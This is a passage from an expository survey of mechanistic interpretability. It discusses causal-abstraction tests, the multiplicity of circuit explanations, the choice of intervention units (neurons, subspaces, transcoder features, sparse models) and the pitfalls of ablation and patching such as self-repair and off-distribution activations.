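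Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

Another option is to allow complicated maps but require them to work on new kinds of input. In their main tests on the two-names task, Sutter and colleagues kept the sentences used for training and testing separate, but the same names could appear in both. In a further experiment with the 410M model they separated the names as well. They could then find no map that worked for the model with random weights. For the trained model, a non-linear map still had a perfect IIA and a linear one scored fairly high. (The main text of the paper mentions only the failure.)

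This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because it separates a model that can do the task from one that can't. We would also expect it if the maps for random models were partly lookup tables, which have no entries for new names. But the experiment covers only one model size and one way of making inputs new. In the trained model, the non-linear map may still have computed part of the task itself, and the experiment doesn't show whether rival algorithms for the same task would fail on new names.

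Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property that the network never computes, so researchers tried checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never agreed on a solution. Even so, comparing each score with an untrained network's would have exposed most of the suspicious matches described here.

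Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network implements the algorithm in these matches, as in the strange equality circuit described earlier, but they doubt that this explains much. They think it is hard to ask for more than a causal match when explaining a fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment. But people usually also want to know how the network will handle untried inputs, or what it will do after more training. An algorithm helps predict this only if new inputs set its variables to the right values, which is unlikely when the map has little to do with how the network works.

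They accept the strange maps because these maps give control over the network, but such control is easy to achieve. In the two-names example, the designer got the answer "John" by finding activations that produce "John". Anyone who can set a layer's activations freely can do that without knowing how the network works. To rule out such maps, we need a requirement beyond successful control, such as generalisation or a limit on complexity.

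They overstate how hard it is to find the required maps. They write that Sutter and colleagues found these maps strikingly hard to identify and could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That matches the results for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but for the other algorithms the search often succeeded, even on untrained networks. Researchers therefore can't rely on implausible maps being too hard to find.

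### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither is identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable under the field's criteria. They used networks small enough to check every possibility.

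The first example was a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. An explanation should establish which operations the network uses and where it carries them out.

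The team started with circuits, running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in these circuits a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations and with the roles of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 536 such assignments each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because the search didn't consider operations spread over several neurons.

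The researchers started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could implement each intermediate step. They kept only placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, and found 159 after discarding those that a broader placement already covered. Both algorithms had perfect placements in the same network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The team trained many networks on various logical operations and varied the number of units per hidden layer. As that number rose from two to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm placement, and none had exactly one circuit-based explanation. These counts are too low because the search for circuits skipped the largest ones.

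Many of the 85 circuits probably differ only in unimportant ways, so they don't represent 85 different mechanisms. If a subnetwork computes XOR perfectly, adding a connection that makes no difference gives another perfect subnetwork. The circuits were also tested only for faithfulness, not for whether the full network needs them. The finding that two different algorithms both had a perfect IIA is harder to dismiss, because that test is supposed to tell algorithms apart.

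The simplicity of the task may also contribute. XOR has only four basic inputs, which leaves few distinct swaps that could expose a false explanation. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several operations at once had fewer explanations for each, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four operations. A language model performs many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it is also much larger, and in these experiments larger networks had more explanations.

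### Whether simplicity can choose

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation that passes the causal test still left more than one in their networks. They also doubt that simplicity should always decide, and ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more node.

Sometimes the simplest explanation is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input, X, that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Either part is enough to make the output equal X, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but doesn't decide between {A} and {B}.

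Further interventions show which of the three circuits is correct. When X is 1 and we force A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit {A} outputs 0. When X is 0 and we force A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the full network every time. It is also the largest of the three, so we would have discarded it before running these interventions if we had preferred smaller circuits.

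It is also unclear what should count towards simplicity. An explanation whose algorithm has only one variable is still complex if the map that aligns the algorithm with the network is an eight-layer neural network. We could count the map's complexity as well, but then we would have to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide this once non-linear maps are allowed.

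If two explanations give the same results under every intervention of interest, there is no harm in using the shorter one. But its brevity is not evidence that the network works as the explanation describes.

### Evidence from larger models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but finding two that pass is enough to show that the explanation isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They split it in two and found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part. Any valid circuit in the first part could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. But those 3,209 would all share the same first part, so the result doesn't show that the network has thousands of very different ways to recognise a digit.

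Three papers from 2026 looked for the same problem in larger models or in the methods used to study them, and their findings differ on how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters while keeping the task the same. The discovery method returned circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. The paper calls this *phantom specialization*, because the circuits look specialised for different inputs but aren't. If this is typical, a researcher may misidentify which parts matter and still correctly describe what they do.

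By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers must make when analysing a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The paper is concerned with explanations filed with regulators, where two competent analysts could submit different accounts of the same model. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since this one changed the method of analysis rather than the inputs.

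*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that whether several explanations pass the causal test also depends on the prompt. It examined groups of neurons of the kind researchers report as controlling an answer, testing every subset of each group in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. One likely reason is that a small push is enough to change an uncertain answer, and many different sets of neurons can provide one.

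### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

If many circuits can implement one algorithm, comparing one circuit from each of two models may reveal little about whether the models work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead compare whole families of implementations. They count two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They try to detect this *interpretive equivalence* without first working out what either explanation is.

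Their method starts by making variants of each model. It changes or removes components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the explanation of the model's behaviour as it was. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. If two models work in the same way, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first model's other variants than to variants of the second. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score they call *congruity*:

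congruity = 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|

Here p1 is the share of trials in which a variant of model 1 is at least as close to another variant of model 1 as to model 2, and p2 is the same with the models swapped. If the models are indistinguishable, both shares should be about one half, which gives a score of about 1. The score is 0.2 if both shares are 90%, and 0 if both are 100%.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built transformers to carry them out. They produced 100 variants of each, with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between models that shared a procedure and low between those that didn't. It also reflected broader similarities, averaging 0.43 between different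 sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

Sun and Toneva next measured congruity on the two-names task, for which earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit, while Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. There were exceptions, such as an unexpectedly high score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. They conclude that Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on this task, so researchers would only need to interpret the smaller one.

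That would save a lot of work, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the first experiment. Models in the same family share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they solved the task differently. This objection applies less to the first experiment because models with the same procedure had different designs.

A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was noticeably higher for full stops, question marks, exclamation marks, and closing brackets and quotation marks. Sun and Toneva had expected this, since predicting where a sentence or bracket should close depends mostly on grammar. This suggests that the model may use the same steps for both tasks, but similar activations are not enough to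 show that it does.

Researchers can use the method without stating an algorithm, but they still need to know which components lie outside the circuit. For the two-names task, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier studies to identify these components. If several circuits pass the usual tests, choosing a different one could produce different variants and perhaps a different score.

Their theory also shows why the choice of maps still matters. Leaving out several error terms, they prove that

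difference between explanations ≤ spread 1 + spread 2 + difference between activations

The spread of an explanation is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. Similar activations guarantee similar explanations when the spreads are small, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful when they are large. If any map is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that almost every circuit implements almost every explanation, so the spread is as large as it can be.

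### Whether understanding needs a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research on people's tendency to want a single explanation for each thing. This preference isn't evidence that a network has only one explanation. They also mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

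Two explanations are equally good by the causal standard if they give the same results under every relevant intervention. There may be no further answer to which of them the network *really* follows. Two explanations can also be compatible because each covers part of the truth. In the network with two copies of X, someone who has found A and someone who has found B have each found a real cause of the output, and they should combine their accounts.

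Having several explanations that pass the causal test becomes a serious problem when they agree on every test researchers ran but disagree about a case that matters. For example, a chat model might refuse harmful requests because it detects that they are harmful, or because it detects certain words they usually contain. Both explanations could pass every swap test on a set of ordinary prompts. But they would disagree about a harmful request that avoids those words, and someone relying on the model's refusals would need to know which was right. Researchers could settle the question with more interventions, on prompts for which the explanations predict different results.

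Understanding requires the explanations that pass the causal test to agree on whatever the researcher is claiming, but it doesn't seem to require that only one explanation passes. If every circuit that passes contains a signal about which name repeats, a researcher can say that the model uses such a signal without knowing which circuit is best. In the XOR network, two algorithms with different intermediate steps passed perfectly, so those tests don't justify saying that the network uses one algorithm's steps rather than the other's. Which explanations pass depends on the maps and interventions allowed, so a full statement of the claim includes them.

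## Which parts of the model to intervene on

A causal description needs variables, and a transformer has no obvious set of them. A variable can be a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a quantity spread over thousands of neurons. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call these units *mediators*, because the input affects the output through them. Their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compares the options by how easily researchers can search through them and how much they can learn from each.

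| Unit | What it makes easier | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or MLP | There are few of them, so researchers can test them all | How the layer holds the information, since a swap changes many things at once |
| Attention head | Seeing how information moves between positions | Most heads have several roles, and other heads may compensate for a missing one |
| Neuron | Each is a single number on a finite list | One neuron may respond to unrelated things, and one concept may involve many neurons |
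| Linear subspace | Capturing a variable spread over many neurons | Any variable the researcher didn't think to look for |
| Learned feature | Finding candidate variables without a hypothesis | Whatever the second model fails to reproduce |

Researchers can test every layer or head by replacing each one in turn, and with enough computing time they can do the same for neurons. Groups of neurons are much harder to search, since even 20 neurons form more than a million groups. Activation space has infinitely many directions, so researchers have to train something to find them. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation to match a variable the researcher already has in mind, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without targeting a particular variable.

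Many researchers moved away from neurons because of *polysemanticity*, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. The concepts remain distinguishable if they usually occur one at a time, but neither neuron represents only one of them.

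A single direction may not be enough either. The survey mentions evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

### Which units locate variables best

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) compared several units of intervention on the same tests. For each task, the team wrote a short algorithm, chose one of its variables, and tried to match that variable to part of a vector inside the model. They scored most matches by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

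One task was a multiple-choice question about the colour of a box. The right answer, brown, is the fourth choice and has the letter D. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. To separate these two steps, we can use a second question whose right answer comes second and whose choices have the letters W, X, Y and Z. Swapping in the position from the second question should change the model's output to "B", the second letter in the original question, while swapping in the answer letter should change it to "X".

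These are the results for three variables in Llama-3.1 8B. Each figure is the average IIA across layers, as a percentage, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Unit | Position of the right choice | Continent a city is in | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from alignment search | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Single entries of the vector | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
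| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. For the three middle rows, the team trained a mask to select the entries, components or features that best matched the variable.

Subspaces did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the raw entries of the vector. We expect alignment search to have an advantage because it shapes its subspace to pass this kind of test, while the masks can only choose among existing units. The poor result for sparse autoencoders is more informative, since they are supposed to supply better units than the raw entries. That result comes from tests of publicly available autoencoders on variables that people had chosen in advance.

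No method found much evidence of a carried digit, and in Gemma-2 2B the scores were at chance. These models may not use such a variable, or they may store it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition based on the benchmark. Linear methods may have missed some variables, but the improvements could also arise because a flexible map can do part of the task itself.

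The benchmark also covers the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which steer the model away from the repeated name. The best match using whole heads assigned the name's position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and its identity to head 8.10. Using subspaces within the heads reduced the squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. Whole heads were therefore a reasonable first choice of unit for this behaviour, though they are too coarse to separate the two signals fully.

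### Attribution graphs

Alignment search can only find a variable that someone has proposed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method that starts from learned features and produces a map of how they interact on one prompt, called an *attribution graph*. The team, at Anthropic, applied it to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has six steps:

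1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is a second network that predicts what the model's MLPs will output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute these predictions for the real MLP outputs. The result is a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention heads.
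3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. At every layer and position, add an *error term* equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. Also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run.
4. Draw a graph that connects the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error terms to the possible next tokens.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute least, and group features with similar roles by hand.
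6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention weights in step 3 makes the direct effects between features simple to calculate:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

For instance, if s has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of t. The input of t is the sum of all such contributions, and t becomes active if that sum is above its threshold.

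The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The team left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text.) After the correction in step 3, the match is exact because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses, so even a transcoder with no useful features would match. The graph also can't show where an error term came from, since error terms have no incoming connections. Evidence that the graph matches how the model works therefore has to come from the interventions in step 6.

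In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features for the word's first letter and then to features that promote "DAG". When the team reversed the sign of the features for one of these words, the features for its first letter became weaker, as the graph predicted. "National" had little influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the method doesn't explain.

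For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one set of paths estimating the sum and another computing its last digit. Reversing the features for the final 6 in "36" changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit intact. Adding 9 to itself would give that final 8, but suppressing the 9 in "59" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself. This account has no separate step for carrying a digit. If other models add similarly, that would explain why the benchmark had so much trouble finding a carry step.

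Ameisen and colleagues report that their interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. This check wasn't fully independent of the graphs, because they held attention fixed in both. The interventions therefore couldn't detect effects that work by changing where heads attend. In the acronym example, they also chose for each intervention the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output.

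Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show what the method can do when it works but are a poor guide to how often it works. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced tools for making these graphs on open models, said that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

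### The case for returning to neurons

MLP neurons are already part of the network, so they need no replacement model or error terms. The benchmark's results don't settle whether they make good units, because it uses "neuron" for any single entry of a vector and most of its tests were on the residual stream. An MLP applies its non-linear function to each of its neurons separately, which gives them a special role that individual entries of the residual stream don't have.

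In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) think that earlier comparisons went wrong by testing the entries of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. Using a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, the team then found that about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 at each token position, reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating them removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large.

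Agreement is a simple behaviour, and the team tested each version on only 40 pairs of sentences. They also studied questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, has made broader claims for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7%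 of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single job that branched out, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentage also changes with the cut-off for ignoring weak activations.

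*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, tested some of these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role in the model's circuits or one role that was far more important than their others.

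The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text for comparison makes this test fairly easy. The description "US states" could pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, since most random passages don't mention a state.

Their simulation test is harder and closer to the causal standard. They ablated a neuron and then replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. The result covers strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence and descriptions are most accurate.

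Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number required rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

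Goodfire's figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the original calculation. If all its neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%.

These numbers are consistent with the finding that 200 neurons control verb agreement, because keeping the overall loss low requires preserving every aspect of the model's prediction, while a circuit only has to preserve one preference. But even if every neuron had a clear one-line description, the whole model wouldn't be easy to understand, since a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

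*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues, in response to Goodfire, that the choice of text also matters. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where neurons that seem easy to interpret on ordinary text may be harder to interpret.

### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that neurons seemed confusing partly because earlier work concentrated on what activates them. They looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, and the context determines only the size and sign of the multiple. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel.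 The inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name.

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They identified each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a technique that estimates which concepts an internal vector represents, so errors in the lens could affect the figure. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the lens averages over many token positions and some very noisy positions distort the result.

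Shone and Dunlap also intervened on neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time could therefore conclude that none of them matters, even if the description of each neuron is accurate.

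In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

The success of MLP neurons is compatible with the benchmark's finding that subspaces work better in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to use superposition to fit extra concepts into the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not into the MLPs, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, the best units to intervene on may be neurons inside the MLPs and directions or subspaces between them. This is still a conjecture, and it doesn't cover which units to use for attention.

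### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model so that its parts are easier to use as variables. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

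The team tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced everything else with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

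The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP process the opening mark, one signalling that it is a quotation mark and the other whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on very long nested lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. The sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. Putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list also caused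 the sparse model to close the list with two brackets.

Individual weights can be interpretable in these models too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in dense models.

Weight-sparse models can't simply replace dense ones. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some neurons in the more complicated circuits still had several roles. The team also considers replacing activations with averages an imperfect test, and thinks full confidence in the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

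It is less clear what these circuits reveal about dense models. The shared mistake on long lists suggests that both kinds of model average over the text, but different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs. For more direct evidence, the team trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations from one to the other at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks, then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect.

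These experiments show that a variable found in a sparse model can help control a dense one. But the team changed only one signal at a time and had trained the sparse models to match the dense one, so the experiments don't show that the dense model uses the rest of the sparse circuit.

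## Under which conditions an intervention is informative

An intervention's effect depends on the prompt, the size of the change, and whatever else the researcher has altered in the network. A *causal regime* is a combination of inputs, units and types of intervention within which the measured cause-and-effect relations stay stable. The hand-built equality network, for example, follows its algorithm whenever some input could have produced its activations, but not when a researcher sets two of its units to 1 at once. The claim that it runs the algorithm is therefore true only in a regime that excludes such interventions.

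Researchers choose the conditions of an intervention, often without stating them. They decide whether to insert values that could occur naturally, how large a change to make, how many parts of the model to change at once, whether to measure direct or total effects, and whether to average over prompts. A poor choice can lead them to miss a real cause or to mistake a part that plays no causal role for one that does.

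### Natural and unnatural values

Replacing part of an activation with values from another run can create a combination that the network never produces, even though the network produced each value itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple example. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the edge of the circle, gives (1, 1), which is outside it at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. This can happen with almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

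An unnatural value does no harm if the later layers don't respond to what is unusual about it. If they use only an activation's sign, setting it to 40 instead of 4 doesn't change what they compute. Grant and colleagues call a divergence *pernicious* when it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. They stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A strange value that doesn't change the output may still disrupt an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

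### The size of the change

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put different interventions on one scale. They used pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, and compared the value inserted into a neuron with its activations on the two statements:

dose = (inserted value − midpoint) ÷ half of (normal value − partner's value)

A dose of +1 leaves the run unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 inserts the value from the partner statement.

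Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, zero ablation has a dose of (0 − 2) ÷ 1 = −2, which overshoots a full swap. On the false statement the dose is +2, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. If the two activations are 3 and 2.8, zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of −29. Mean ablation usually has a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. Researchers who use these methods don't choose the dose, and it varies between prompts.

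### When other parts compensate

Suppose one head adds 2 points to the right answer's score, and a later head responds to it by subtracting 1.5. If we remove the first head, the subtraction stops too, and the score falls by only 0.5. The first head's *direct effect* is 2 and its *total effect* is 0.5. Both numbers are correct, but a researcher who sees only the 0.5 may conclude that the head hardly matters.

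Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues had already found it in GPT-2's backup name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported it between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Rushing and Nanda later concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

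Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it does have one, and that nothing in the model reacts to the damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two *core* neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The team varied the dose given to these neurons and measured how much 81 downstream units contributed to the right verdict. For most units, the results fitted a straight line:

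contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the units' contributions at +½ and −½ to within a median of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only when the core neurons were severely weakened would instead have stayed level at first and then bent upwards. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The team calls units with negative slopes *counterweights*. A counterweight opposes the core neurons in the intact model, so weakening the core neurons also weakens its opposition. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, so the linear formula holds only in the range of natural activations.

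In GPT-2's two-names circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could be applied to followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that some apparent backup was present before the intervention. It doesn't cover every case, because three heads didn't fit, the main experiments used one task with a one-word answer, and the team had picked units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

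*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, and its results suggest that more than one process can be involved in how other heads respond. Heads that normally hold back copying almost stopped doing so, which fits the idea that they act as a counterweight. The net contribution of backup heads also grew. Blocking only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce that growth, so it was not simply a response to the loss of that input.

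The background note *Causal Interventions* describes the effect of ablating a single part as a lower bound on one kind of causal role. This is reasonable when other parts compensate, but an ablation with a dose of −29 could just as easily exaggerate the role. Removing the part and its suspected backup together is a better check. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this approach to search for backups, removing a circuit and finding which previously weak components now matter. It concludes that an explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how causal responsibility shifts after a disruption. Anyone who plans to delete the circuit needs that description, though a less complete one is enough to explain how the intact model gets its answer. Removing more parts also takes the network further from its normal state, so a large effect from a joint ablation needs its own check.

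### When a patch opens an inactive pathway

The opposite mistake is to credit a part that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network that copies its input x:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
output = 2 × h2 + h3

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. The two runs differ along that direction only because of h1, but the patch changes both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect from changing the input to 5, although the patch left h3 unchanged.

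Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. They trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP to carry the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Patching the *whole* MLP activation slightly increased that preference, by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7% for the direction, 123.6% for the whole stream and 127.5% after a comparable removal. (A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

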